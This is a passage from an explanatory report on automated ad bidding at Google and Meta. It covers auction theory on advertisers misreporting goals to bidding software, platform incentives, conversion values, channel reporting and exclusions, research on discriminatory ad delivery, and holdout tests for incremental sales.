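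Mehta and Perlroth (2023) compare these two kinds of instruction in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*. They call the $5 rule marginal bidding, because it limits the price of each sale rather than the average price. They prove that software with a target CPA will bid at least the target for a conversion, and often more. If the platform keeps to its announced auction rules, an owner who picks the right target can get the same result as with marginal bidding, but she has to know enough about prices to pick it.

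It's therefore odd that so many advertisers use average targets. Mehta and Perlroth, who both work at Google, suggest that distrust of the platform could be a reason. Suppose the platform can raise its reserve price, the minimum it will accept, after seeing the bids. An owner who bids $5 for every sale has revealed her limit, so the platform can charge her close to $5 each time. With an average target, a higher reserve price leaves her less room for expensive sales, so the platform loses volume. In their model, an owner who expects the platform to raise its reserve price this way earns more with the average target. The model covers only one round of bidding, and they acknowledge that audits and repeated dealings can reduce the problem.

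Aggarwal and colleagues mention a more ordinary explanation, that companies give their marketing departments a volume goal and a spending limit to reduce risk. An average CPA is also easy to check against a report, while the cost of the last sale usually isn't visible. This explanation seems at least as likely as distrust for a small shop, whose owner may never have thought about reserve prices.

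The cost of the last sale also matters when reading the channel report, where the boot shop's average cost per sale was $37.50 on Search and $100 on YouTube. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, the best division of a budget makes the last conversion cost the same on every channel. Search may offer many sales at $20 and then a few at $100, while nearly all of YouTube's cost about $100. Moving money from YouTube to Search would then gain no sales, even though Search's average is lower.

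### When the auctioneer also places the bid

*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) explains that Amazon and LinkedIn, like Google and Meta, act for both the buyer and the seller of advertising space. When a platform sells its own space, everything the advertiser spends is revenue for the platform. An independent company can also run the bidding software, but its revenue doesn't necessarily rise with the price of each advertisement.

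Their interests can diverge even if the bidding software pursues only the advertiser's stated goal. That goal gives no value to unspent money, so the software normally keeps spending until it reaches the limit set by the budget or the target. Aggarwal and colleagues show that the advertiser then pays the most her instructions allow for the value she receives.

In the example with three sales, suppose the platform sets a reserve price of $3 for the first opportunity, which would otherwise have cost $1. The total cost rises from $13 to $15, and the ROAS falls to exactly 2. This still meets the target, so the software buys all three opportunities. The platform receives $2 more, and the owner's profit drops from $2 to zero.

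Some published versions of the problem explicitly include the platform's interests. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several authors from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, adds limits for the platform alongside the advertiser's budget and target CPA. For example, total platform revenue must not fall below what a baseline bidding strategy would produce. A new strategy that won every advertiser the same sales at lower prices could break that limit, even though every advertiser would prefer it.

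The simulation by Yang and colleagues also sets a floor price for each opportunity, at 80 percent of the lowest winning cost in the original data. Without the floor, the bidding programs could learn to bid low together, which would save advertisers money and reduce the platform's revenue. Yang and colleagues describe the floor as a way to prevent collusion. That makes some sense when one company supplies the bidding software to every advertiser, because the bids no longer come from independent competitors. But the company that sets the floor also benefits from setting it higher.

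The platform has reasons to look after advertisers. Yang and colleagues reduce a bidding method's score when it exceeds an advertiser's target CPA, because exceeding the target erodes trust and hurts the platform later. In a 13-day test on Kuaishou, their new method raised advertisers' spending by 0.30 percent and the paper's measure of conversions by 0.68 percent compared with the existing method. Both sides seem to have gained slightly, although the paper counts the extra spending as an improvement.

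Platforms also need people to keep looking at their pages. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes platform bidding as pursuing the advertiser's goal subject to the platform's own revenue. It also explains that upsetting or uninteresting advertisements can drive users away. Platforms therefore have a reason to consider an advertisement's quality as well as its bid, as Google does.

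A seller that knows each buyer's limits could in principle charge them different prices. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) gives an example with one supply of advertising space and two buyers. The first values the whole supply at $10 but has only $6, and the second values it at $4 and has $4. If the seller charges each buyer their own valuation, it can sell 60 percent to the first for $6 and the rest to the second for $1.60, making $7.60. With a single price, it can make only $6. Caragiannis and colleagues consider personal prices undesirable and possibly illegal, and study a system with one price for each good. They prove that this system always earns at least half the maximum revenue possible with personal prices.

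None of these papers shows what Google or Meta run. Yang and colleagues tested their method at Kuaishou, and Caragiannis and colleagues analysed a mathematical model. The survey by Google researchers includes no platform-revenue limit in its basic bidding problem, but it reviews theory and doesn't document Performance Max. An advertiser can't tell from her campaign's overall results either. A ROAS of exactly 2 could come from software that bought every sale her target allowed, or from a platform that raised its prices as far as the target permitted.

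## Steering through values, customer data and creative material

An advertiser who doesn't set bids can still change what the bidding software counts as success. Each bid depends on the predicted value of a click, and the advertiser helps set that value by telling the platform what a conversion is worth. She can also describe her customers, exclude some searches and choose what her advertisements show. The software must follow some of these inputs but treats others only as suggestions.

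### Cheap forms and valuable forms

Suppose a kitchen-fitting company advertises to get people to fill in a quote request form. The completed forms come from two sources, and each new customer brings $2,000 of profit before advertising costs.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per form | $20 | $50 |
| Share of forms that lead to a customer | 2% | 10% |
| Cost per customer | $1,000 | $500 |
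| Expected profit per form, before advertising | $40 | $200 |

Software that counts every form equally buys from A, because A's forms are cheaper, and the company pays $1,000 per customer. If the company values A's forms at $40 and B's at $200, software that maximizes conversion value buys from B, at $500 per customer. A $10,000 budget then brings 20 customers instead of 10. But a manager who watches only the average cost per form will think the campaign has got worse, because that cost rises from $20 to $50.

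The company can enter these values through a rule if the two sources differ in location, device or audience. Google's *About conversion value rules* gives the example of a business that values all leads at $5 but knows that leads from California are worth $10. A rule that doubles the value of Californian conversions changes the reported value, but it changes the bids only if the campaign aims for conversion value.

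Google also notes that its bidding software already accounts for location, device and customer lists. If Californians fill in the form more often, the software can learn this from the reported conversions. The rule should cover only what happens after the form is submitted, or the company will count the same advantage twice.

The values matter mainly in relation to one another. If only the budget limits a campaign, doubling every value changes nothing, because the software has the same money to spend and ranks the clicks in the same order. With a ROAS target, doubling every value has the same effect as halving the target.

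A rule can't separate A from B if both attract people from the same places on the same devices. The company can instead store the identifier that Google attaches to each click and, when someone signs a contract, send it back with the value of the sale. With enough imported sales, the prediction model can learn which clicks lead to customers as well as which lead to submitted forms.

### Paying more for new customers

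The boot shop may value a first order more than a repeat order, because a new customer may come back. Google's New Customer Value mode adds a fixed sum to the value of a customer's first purchase. Google recommends a sum equal to the revenue a new customer brings over their lifetime minus a typical first purchase. If a typical new customer spends $120 now and $80 later, the owner sets the sum at $80, and the software treats the first order as worth $200.

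This changes her reports too. If 30 of her 60 monthly sales go to new customers, the reported value rises from $7,200 to $9,600 and ROAS from 2.4 to 3.2, although the shop's revenue is unchanged. *Customer Acquisition in Performance Max*, by the agency Big Flare, notes that advertisers can report this extra value separately. But an owner who keeps her old ROAS target has made it easier to meet, perhaps without realizing it. Google also fills in a recommended value by default, so an owner who accepts it lets Google set part of her goal.

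The stricter New Customer Only mode does not bid to reach existing customers. Google must first recognize them from past online purchases or lists the shop uploads, according to Google's *Using new customer acquisition goal with store goals*. Google's *Activate the new customer acquisition goal* warns that some existing customers may still see the advertisements for "privacy and technical reasons".

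Until 2025, Google's reports labelled some buyers "Unknown". Google's *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (2025) announced that it would estimate whether they were new or existing customers instead. This makes the reports tidier but hides which buyers Google was unsure about. A shop that wants better figures can send Google each buyer's status from its own website.

### Hints and prohibitions

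The effect of a customer list depends on where the owner enters it. In New Customer Only mode, the software should not bid for people on the list. When the owner enters the list as an audience signal, it is only a suggestion.

| Input | What it does | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion values, value rules and imported sales | Change what the software tries to maximize | The software must use the values, but chooses what to buy |
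| New Customer Value | Adds a sum to first purchases | Same as other values |
| New Customer Only | Excludes existing customers | Yes, if Google recognizes them |
| Customer list as an audience signal | Describes likely buyers | No |
| Search themes | Suggest relevant searches | No |
| Negative keywords and brand exclusions | Rule out searches | Yes, on Search and Shopping |
| Product filters | Choose which products an asset group shows | Yes |
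| Creative | Supplies what people see and influences who sees it | Partly; software can combine it and add to it |

Search themes are most useful for facts missing from the shop's website. Google's *About search themes* suggests "event apparel printing" for a business whose page covers custom t-shirts. If many of the boot shop's customers are postal workers but its site never mentions them, the owner could add "boots for postal workers". She can enter up to 50 themes for each asset group, according to Google's *Use search themes with your Performance Max campaign*.

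Negative keywords can narrow a campaign, but only on Search and Shopping, according to Google's *Negative keywords in Performance Max campaigns*. Excluding "free boots" won't keep the advertisement away from a YouTube video about free boots. Google has raised the limit from 100 negative keywords per campaign to 10,000, according to *More goals and image controls coming to Performance Max*. It also offers a preview of their likely effect, and warns in *Estimate the impact of adding negative keywords to your Performance Max campaign* that an advertiser can lose valuable conversions by adding them. Brand exclusions can cover a rival's or partner's name as well as the shop's own, as PPC Land's *Performance Max Campaigns* describes.

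The 2025 announcement also made age and device targeting available throughout Performance Max, so location and language are no longer the only firm limits on the audience.

Product feeds let the owner treat products differently. Boots with a 50 percent margin break even at a ROAS of 2, while sale items with a 25 percent margin need 4. She could put them in separate campaigns, each with its own target. Google allows up to 100 Performance Max campaigns in an account but recommends combining them where possible. Combining is probably better for a shop with 60 sales a month, since splitting would leave each campaign with fewer sales to learn from. She could account for the different margins without splitting the campaign by reporting each order's profit instead of its revenue.

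### Creative as targeting on Meta

On Meta, where most audience settings are suggestions, much of the targeting depends on what the advertisement shows. If the boot shop's advertisement shows a muddy dog, dog owners are more likely to respond, and the software can then look for people similar to them. Meta's newer models also use the content of an advertisement, so the dog may affect who sees it before anyone has clicked. A shop that once picked dog owners from a menu can now make an advertisement for them and leave the audience open.

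In Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation*, agencies say that Andromeda, Meta's system for shortlisting advertisements, favours varied creative shown to a broad audience. Aaron Edwards, who runs the agency The Charles Group, said several distinct concepts work best, though marketers often think they need a huge number of minor variations. Two versions of the dog advertisement with different button colours will probably appeal to the same people, while an advertisement about boots for wide feet lets the software find a different group.

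This can mean a lot more work. One client asked Edwards's agency for 300 pieces of creative under a single concept. After the agency planned five new concepts for each of four types of customer, the job grew to 1,000 pieces.

Other practitioners warn against confusing volume with variety. New Engen's *How to Improve Meta Ad Performance* (2026) describes a team whose 20 new advertisements have different openings, headlines and presenters but may all communicate the same idea. Jon Loomer Digital's *What Creative Diversification Actually Means* says that many advertisers who used AI to produce 50 advertisements per ad set were disappointed. An agency head writing for RevenueCat, which sells subscription software to app makers, met a founder who uploads 500 new advertisements a day, and argues that more volume doesn't always help.

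The advice fits what Meta has published about its ranking system, but it is professional opinion, and some of it comes from agencies that sell creative work. A good test would randomly assign people to see either five distinct concepts or fifty variants of one concept, with the same budget for each set. Creative material is also only a hint about whom to reach, so Meta can still show the dog advertisement to people without dogs. An advertiser who must exclude a group needs a firm limit.

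### Should an advertiser state its true goal?

An owner's instructions to her bidding software affect how her rivals' software bids, which changes the prices she pays. She may therefore have a reason not to tell her software the truth, even though it pursues whatever goal she enters.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, prove that an advertiser can gain by misreporting. In their model, each advertiser reports a budget or a target CPA. The bidding programs then respond to one another until they reach an equilibrium, where none can do better within its limit by changing its bids. One of their examples has two advertisers and four searches, sold in second-price auctions. Suppose the boot shop is one of them, with a true budget of $20, and its rival has $49.

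| Search | Value to the boot shop | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.10 | $1 |
| Second | $40 | $20 |
| Third | $30 | $25 |
| Fourth | $20 | $100 |

If the shop reports $20, the programs can settle on bids of 70 percent of value for the shop and 91 percent for the rival. The shop wins the first two searches, worth $42.10, for $19.11. If it reports $10, the programs settle on bids of full value for the shop and about 22 percent of value for the rival. The rival can't afford the $50 that the third and fourth searches would now cost, so it takes only the fourth. The shop wins the other three, worth $72.10, for $10.

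The smaller budget helps by ruling out the bad outcome. With $20, the programs could settle on either set of bids and might get stuck on the first. The first set is impossible with $10 because it would cost the shop $19.11.

To find this lie, the owner would need to know her rival's budget and how much the rival values each search. The model assumes that everyone has this information, and that advertisers want as much value as possible and don't care about unspent money. Alimohammadi and colleagues get the same general result for first-price auctions, but also find conditions under which honesty is best for two advertisers. Roughly, both must value the same searches highly, so that competition is intense everywhere.

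Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider this definition of honesty too strict because it compares the worst result of telling the truth with the best result of lying. They instead compare the two worst results with each other, and the two best. By either comparison, second-price auctions give advertisers with a target CPA no reason to understate it, although the proof covers only two advertisers when each program must bid a fixed multiple of value. Their results don't cover budgets. In the boot shop's example, lying still has the better worst result, because a report of $20 can lead to the bad equilibrium and a report of $10 can't.

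Both papers assume that the programs reach an equilibrium, but bids can also keep cycling, a problem that *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) examines.

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan study software that learns from repeated auctions, and they do not assume that its bids settle. Each program minimizes regret, meaning that over time it does almost as well as if it had made the best single bid throughout. They simulate two bidders who repeatedly compete in second-price auctions for an item worth $1 to one and 50 cents to the other. After a short initial phase, the bidder with the higher value always wins, so the losing program gains nothing by bidding 50 cents rather than less. The winner ends up paying about 27 cents on average.

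Suppose an advertiser who values the item at 40 cents faces the rival who values it at 50 cents. She always loses if she tells her software her true value, but if she tells it the item is worth $1, she always wins and gains about 13 cents each time. Kolumbus and Nisan find that honesty is best in first-price auctions. Their setting has no budgets or target CPAs, which helps explain why this finding differs from that of Alimohammadi and colleagues. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect the effect on second-price auctions to be smaller when many advertisers compete.

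Lying to its own software can help one user but hurt everyone if rivals do the same. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows this with two firms whose software decides how much to produce. When both firms report their true costs, each earns a profit of 1/36. If only one understates its costs, its software produces more, the other firm's software cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both misreport their costs to maximize their own profits, each earns 1/50, 28 percent less than when both are honest.

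The boot shop's owner has little reason to lie. She doesn't know her rivals' budgets, and entering half her own might just halve her advertising. A large advertiser could try several budgets or targets and keep whichever works best, without knowing why it works. These results give the kitchen company no reason to misstate the relative value of forms from A and B.

### Few sales, late sales and privacy law

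The kitchen company also has to estimate the share of forms that lead to customers, which is 2 percent for A and 10 percent for B. If it spends $1,000 on each source, it gets 50 forms from A and 20 from B, which on average lead to one customer from A and two from B. But about 38 percent of the time, A will produce at least as many customers as B by chance. A small firm that sets its values after one such month could easily steer its money towards the worse source.

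Small firms also struggle to use some of the customer tools. Lists of high-value customers need at least 1,000 active users, according to AYKO's *How to Set Up the ‘New Customers (High Value)’ Goal*. Even if every sale went to a different person, the boot shop would take almost 17 months to reach 1,000 buyers, high-value or not. Big Flare recommends a separate new-customer campaign only if it will get at least a few hundred conversions a month.

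If people take three months to choose a kitchen, the software spends three months' money before it has data on which forms led to sales. To avoid this delay, the company can value each form at $40 or $200 when it arrives, based on past sales, and correct the value later. Google's *Impact of conversion value rules on Smart Bidding and performance* suggests a similar shortcut, using customers' short-term value to estimate which audiences will be worth more over their lifetime. These estimates can go out of date. If B starts sending worse leads, the software will keep valuing each one at $200 until someone changes the value or enough new sales data arrives.

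Platforms value first-party data (a business's data about its own customers) more now that they can track less elsewhere, but privacy law limits what a business can send them. In the European Union, a customer's email address is personal data, so the shop needs a legal basis, such as consent, to share it for advertising. The shop still needs one if it scrambles the addresses before uploading them, because the platform still matches them to people. If many past customers refuse, the list will be incomplete, and the software may mistake long-time customers for new ones and pay extra to win them.

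Google also restricts some value-rule conditions for advertisements about housing, employment and credit, areas in which US law forbids discrimination. For example, a lender may be unable to set a rule that assigns a higher value to borrowers in one district, even if it knows they are more profitable.

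## What advertisers say they can no longer see or choose

Advertisers can steer the software only indirectly, through conversion values, customer lists and creative. Many would rather see what each part of a campaign cost and stop paying for the parts that don't work. Complaints about lost visibility are mostly about Performance Max, which for years did not show how it had divided the budget between channels. Advertisers also complain that they have lost control over money spent on outside websites, on searches for their own names and, at Meta, on people who seldom respond. Researchers have also found that the software can show a job or housing advertisement mainly to one sex or race even though nobody requested it, and the advertiser may never notice.

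Most of the complaints about spending come from agency staff who told the trade press about their own clients' campaigns. They know the products well, but we can't judge how common a problem is from a handful of quotations. Clients also pay agencies partly to make the choices that the software now makes. Google has provided better evidence that many advertisers wanted channel figures. Its product director Akabas (2025), in *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max*, called them "a top-requested feature".

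In a study by Optmyzr, which sells software for managing advertising accounts, 51 percent of advertisers put more than half their budget into Performance Max at a time when they could not see results by channel. Those accounts also had the highest return on ad spend, though that may be because advertisers who do well with a product tend to spend more on it. The study did not measure opinions, so this heavy use doesn't show that advertisers were content.

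### Why Google withheld channel figures

At launch, Performance Max reported results for the whole campaign but not how much it spent on each channel. The boot shop's owner could see that $3,000 had produced 60 sales, but not whether $100 or $2,000 of it had gone to YouTube. According to AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google’s Performance Max*, outside software companies recovered some of the missing information, such as which video advertisements had run, but their methods were inconsistent.

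When an advertiser asked about this in Google's help centre, a spokesperson replied that Performance Max "intentionally" didn't show channel figures (Search Engine Land, *Google says Performance Max ‘intentionally’ doesn’t show channel-specific KPIs*). The spokesperson argued that a channel's average ROAS or CPA can mislead because it doesn't show what the next conversion there would cost. The best channel may differ from one auction to the next, and the software chooses between them in real time. Julie Bacchini, president of the marketing firm Neptune Moon, summed up the reply as "Trust us to always do what's best."

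Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* makes the same argument and adds that customers move between channels as they search, watch and shop. Google therefore advises advertisers to judge the campaign as a whole.

Akabas gave AdExchanger two more reasons for withholding the figures. Google worried that advertisers would misinterpret unexplained figures or not know what to do with them, and it wanted Performance Max to get advertisers to buy across several channels instead of one at a time. AdExchanger added that Google had no privacy reason for withholding the figures, and that the product spent money in places a human buyer might deliberately avoid. Hiding the figures also suited Google because an advertiser who saw what those places cost might have left before the software had time to produce results.

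Google is right that averages can mislead, which is a reason to publish the cost of the next sale beside them. The metrics Google lists for its channel report still don't include that cost. Google's argument also relies on the software's count of sales. If that count includes buyers who were about to order anyway, the next YouTube sale can look cheaper than it is, and its marginal return would be misleading too.

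### What the reports show in late 2026

On April 30, 2025, Google announced the channel report and more detailed reports on searches and creative. The search report would be as detailed as the one for an ordinary Search campaign, although Search Engine Journal noted that privacy thresholds would still apply. The creative report already showed conversions, and Google added impressions, clicks and cost for each image, video or piece of text.

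The channel report began as a test. By November 6 it covered every Performance Max campaign, and separate figures for Search Partners were due within weeks (Chen and Erkaya, 2025, *Access new inventory and channel performance reporting in Performance Max campaigns*). By then Google had also added costs to the report's main chart and introduced columns for return on investment (Adegbola, *Google Ads Performance Max gets asset and channel reporting*).

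In February 2026, some advertisers began to see which Search Partner sites had carried their advertisements, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Surfaces PMax Search Partner Domains In Placement Report*. Google's documentation had said since March 2024 that the placement report covered these sites, but many advertisers had found it empty, and some still did. In March 2026, Google added results by age range and gender, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds New Performance Max Controls And Reporting Features*.

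Until June 15, the cost and sales figures for individual products in Performance Max covered only the Search networks. If a YouTube advertisement sold a shop's winter boots, the product report left that sale out. Google then extended the report to all networks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Performance Max Product Reporting All Networks* quotes a practitioner's warning that accounts would show a sudden jump in impressions and clicks even though performance hadn't changed.

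The owner can now see cost and sales by channel, product and creative, but still not by website. The channel report gives only one combined cost for all Search Partners, including the newly named sites.

### Cutting spending on a poor channel

For the first months of channel reporting, advertisers who disliked what the reports showed could do little about it. Google's *Optimization tips for channel performance* suggests better creative, as well as higher budgets or looser targets so that the campaign can reach more channels. The last two suggestions don't suit an advertiser who wants to spend less on one channel.

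In the summer of 2026, Google gave a limited group of advertisers two checkboxes to opt out of Search Partners and the Display Network. David Dweck, president of the agency Go Fish Digital, told Digiday that both were "remnant inventory" (leftover advertising space) and that Google had forced advertisers to buy it. Buyers at three other agencies asked for the checkboxes, but Google refused. Google would not say why it had added them. Digiday suggested the reason was new competition from advertising in ChatGPT, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

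One agency, PMG, gave a more favourable account. Its head of search marketing said the new reports and controls had encouraged clients to spend more on Performance Max, and that several clients that had moved money from Google Shopping campaigns after tests had increased their Performance Max spending by an average of 10 percent.

The channel priorities and spending caps announced that October go further than the checkboxes, but they leave Google's own channels in one group.

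| What looks poor | Can she see its cost? | Can she cut its spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Search Partners | Yes | Yes, with a cap or a ban |
| Display Network | Yes | Yes, with a cap or a ban |
| YouTube, Discover, Gmail or Maps | Yes | Not separately, outside a small test |
| One outside website | No, only impressions | Yes, by banning the site |

Every channel starts at high priority, so nothing changes until the owner acts. Even then, Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Target Changes Don’t Reset Learning* explains that priorities affect spending only on days when the budget limits the campaign. If the boot shop has a target CPA and regularly spends $60 of its $100 daily budget, marking the Display Network as low priority will probably do nothing. A cap would limit Display spending, but Google could spend the freed money on YouTube instead of Search.

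Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* (2026) describes a small test that gives advertisers more control, with a slider for each channel that loosens or tightens the cost per acquisition the software accepts there. An advertiser with an overall target of $50 might in effect lower the target for YouTube to $40, which would favour Search over YouTube.

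She would also have trouble telling whether any cut had helped. Sales of about 60 a month can easily vary by eight in either direction by chance. If she bans the Display Network and sales fall from 60 to 55, the drop may be due to the ban or to chance.

### Searches for the shop's own name

Advertisers objected early on that Performance Max bought ads on searches for their own names and products. AdExchanger says they were "rightly horrified", because the software could spend little on these ads and be credited with sales that were about to happen anyway.

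Suppose 20 of the boot shop's 60 sales come from people who searched for the shop by name, and advertising to them costs $15 a sale, or $300 in total. The other 40 sales cost $2,700, or $67.50 each. The campaign's overall CPA is $50, which hides how much the shop pays to reach people who weren't already looking for it. Software that counts all sales equally will tend to buy the name searches first, even if nobody intends to mislead the shop, because they are the cheapest way to meet the goal it was given.

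It takes an experiment to find out how many of those 20 people would have bought without the advertisement. In the meantime, advertisers wanted to exclude the searches, and Google made some of its earliest concessions on this. It introduced negative keywords for individual Performance Max campaigns as a test in 2024 and extended them to all advertisers in 2025. In August 2025, it still told advertisers that negative keywords "aren't always needed", because the product already looks for searches that perform well.

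An owner who wants to exclude her name has three options, and they differ in ways that matter:

- A negative keyword for the whole account also stops her ordinary Search campaigns from appearing when people look for the shop.
- A negative keyword for the Performance Max campaign avoids that problem but doesn't catch misspellings.
- A brand exclusion blocks clear misspellings and the name in other scripts.

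Google recommends the brand exclusion for most cases. It should block a search only when the words clearly refer to the brand, so a shop named Summit could still appear for "boots for a summit hike". A shop with a product feed can also block its text advertisements on searches for its name and still show its Shopping advertisements there.

These exclusions make the report easier to interpret, but they can make the campaign look like a failure. If the owner excludes her name and the 20 customers find the shop through its free search listing, she saves $300 and loses no sales, but her reported CPA rises from $50 to $67.50.

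### Placements and audiences on Meta

Jeremy Schulkin, a senior vice president at the agency Hawke Media, told Marketing Brew that Advantage+ tends to overspend on "lower quality placements, low engagement demographics and regions". His agency still puts 60 to 70 percent of its Meta spending through Advantage+ campaigns. He gave no figures for the overspending, and a placement with little engagement can still produce sales. An advertiser would need the cost per sale for each placement, demographic and region, and preferably a test, to know whether the software had allocated the budget badly.

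Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch felt pressure to accept some of Meta's creative suggestions so that her clients' campaigns wouldn't get "dinged". She also had to hunt for features that Meta had switched on by default.

Meta's spokesperson, Alisha Swinteck, denied that the company penalises advertisers for opting out, and said that using Advantage+ tools is not a weighted factor in delivery. She acknowledged that the system may prompt advertisers to turn automation back on because, she said, Meta's data showed that most of them get better results with it. Her reply answers Owen more directly than Schulkin. Some advertisers could still get poor placements even if most get better results, and Marketing Brew quotes no figures from Meta on how often that happens.

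### An audience that nobody chose

Academic researchers have tested one kind of unwanted audience much more carefully. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to find out who saw them when the targeting was neutral. In each experiment, they ran the advertisements at the same time and with the same audience settings, changing only one thing, such as the budget or the picture.

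When only the daily budget varied, from $1 to $50, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55 percent at the lowest budgets to under 45 percent at the highest. This is probably because reaching women costs more, so ads with small budgets lose more of the auctions for them.

The advertisement's content mattered much more. An advertisement about bodybuilding went to an audience that was more than 75 percent men on average, and one about cosmetics to an audience that was more than 90 percent women. Most of the difference came from the picture. Ali and colleagues then made pictures 98 percent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but a computer could still read the image. Among all US users, the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached an audience that was about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for pictures of stereotypically female subjects. Viewers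 couldn't have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so the difference strongly suggests that Facebook's software had classified the pictures itself.

Facebook reported gender but not race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook's location report showed roughly which group had seen an advertisement. For housing advertisements, they repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case the difference came from local demand instead of race.

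Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job on Facebook, using five pictures for each, and asked Facebook to optimize for clicks. The audience for the five lumber advertisements together was over 90 percent men and over 70 percent white. The audience for the janitor advertisements was over 65 percent women and over 75 percent Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent women, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent Black. Audiences for the housing advertisements ranged from 51 percent to over 72 percent Black. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own advertisements, not all job and housing advertisements on Facebook.

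The way Meta ranks advertisements helps explain the results. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

**total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

If the model predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click on an advertisement for lumber jobs, the same bid counts for twice as much when the viewer is a man. The software may be very good at getting the clicks the employer asked for, but the employer never chose to advertise mainly to men, and US law prohibits discrimination in job advertising.

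### What Meta changed

In 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits by removing age, gender and ZIP code targeting from housing, job and credit advertisements. This limited what advertisers could choose, but the experiments by Ali and colleagues had shown skewed delivery even when advertisers made no such choice. A June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department addressed delivery. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum available under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

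The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible share is the group's part of all the advertising that people in the chosen audience saw on Meta over the previous 30 days. The delivered share is its part of the impressions for this advertisement. The difference is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

where Σ adds up the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but the advertisement goes 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is 10 percent. The system then raises or lowers bids to bring the shares closer together. For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the gender variance at or below 10 percent in 91.7 percent of cases, and the variance by estimated race in 81 percent. The Justice Department said court oversight would run until June 27, 2026.

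Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with the system and one without. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of each person reached, so the same budget showed the opportunity to fewer people. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system changes their bids or costs. When the researchers split the budget between groups instead, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than with Meta's method.

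They also criticise the target for counting impressions instead of people, because Meta could improve the figures by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few men. Meta could also meet the target by showing the advertisement to fewer women without reaching any more men. And an advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could concentrate on small advertisers. These weaknesses in the settlement's terms don't prove that Meta exploited them.

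The dispute has continued in Europe. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview by Anadolu Ajansı, the Dutch lawyer Berty Bannor said that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found gender discrimination in Meta's delivery of job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had advertised real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that the platform still showed them selectively by gender.

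Meta's system also covers only housing, jobs and credit. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raises the concern that ads for other opportunities may also be delivered unevenly by race. A college that asks Meta for as many applications as possible could end up advertising mainly to one racial group. Meta's standard reports would not have revealed this when Ali and colleagues studied them, because they had no breakdown by race.

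## Whether the reported sales were caused by the advertising

An owner who leaves every decision but the goal to the software needs to know whether the goal was met. The platform counts sales that followed its advertisements, but some of those customers would have bought anyway. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened without the advertising. Measuring them requires comparing people who saw the advertisements with similar people who did not.

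Suppose a campaign spends $20,000 on advertising to 100,000 people and reports 1,000 sales, or $20 per sale. Another 100,000 people, drawn at random from the same audience, see none of the advertisements, and 800 of them buy. So 800 of the campaign's 1,000 sales would probably have happened anyway. The other 200 are incremental, and they cost $100 each.

If each sale earns $50 before advertising, as at the boot shop, the campaign seems to make a profit of $30,000 but actually loses $10,000. The platform's count of 1,000 sales can still be accurate.

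### Attribution, holdouts and regional tests

Attribution rules usually have a time limit, such as seven days after a click. Extending the limit to 28 days would raise the number of reported sales without increasing actual sales. The count can also be too low, because someone may see an advertisement and buy in a physical shop two months later. Whatever the time limit, the count does not measure what customers would have done without the advertising.

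A holdout test withholds the advertising from some people at random to find out whether it caused the reported sales. Meta calls its version a Lift test. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Meta randomly assigns people to a test group or a control group and runs the usual auctions for both. If the advertisement wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the next best advertisement instead. Meta then compares all the purchases in the two groups, whether or not it can link them to an advertisement.

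An older method showed the control group a public service announcement instead of the advertisement. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* why this fails on a platform that chooses its viewers. The software targets the announcement like any other advertisement, showing it to people likely to respond to it, who may differ from the people it would pick for an advertisement for boots.

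Holdout tests need a lot of sales to give a precise estimate. In the example with 100,000 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 120 to 280 incremental sales, or roughly $70 to $170 each. If the control group had only 10,000 people, the interval would run from about 15 to 385, which is too wide to be much use.

This test is harder for the boot shop, which makes 60 sales a month. If its advertising raises sales by 25 percent, as in the example, and the shop withholds it from half its audience, it can expect about 24 sales a month from that half and 30 from the other. A gap of six often occurs by chance, so the shop would need to run the test for about a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

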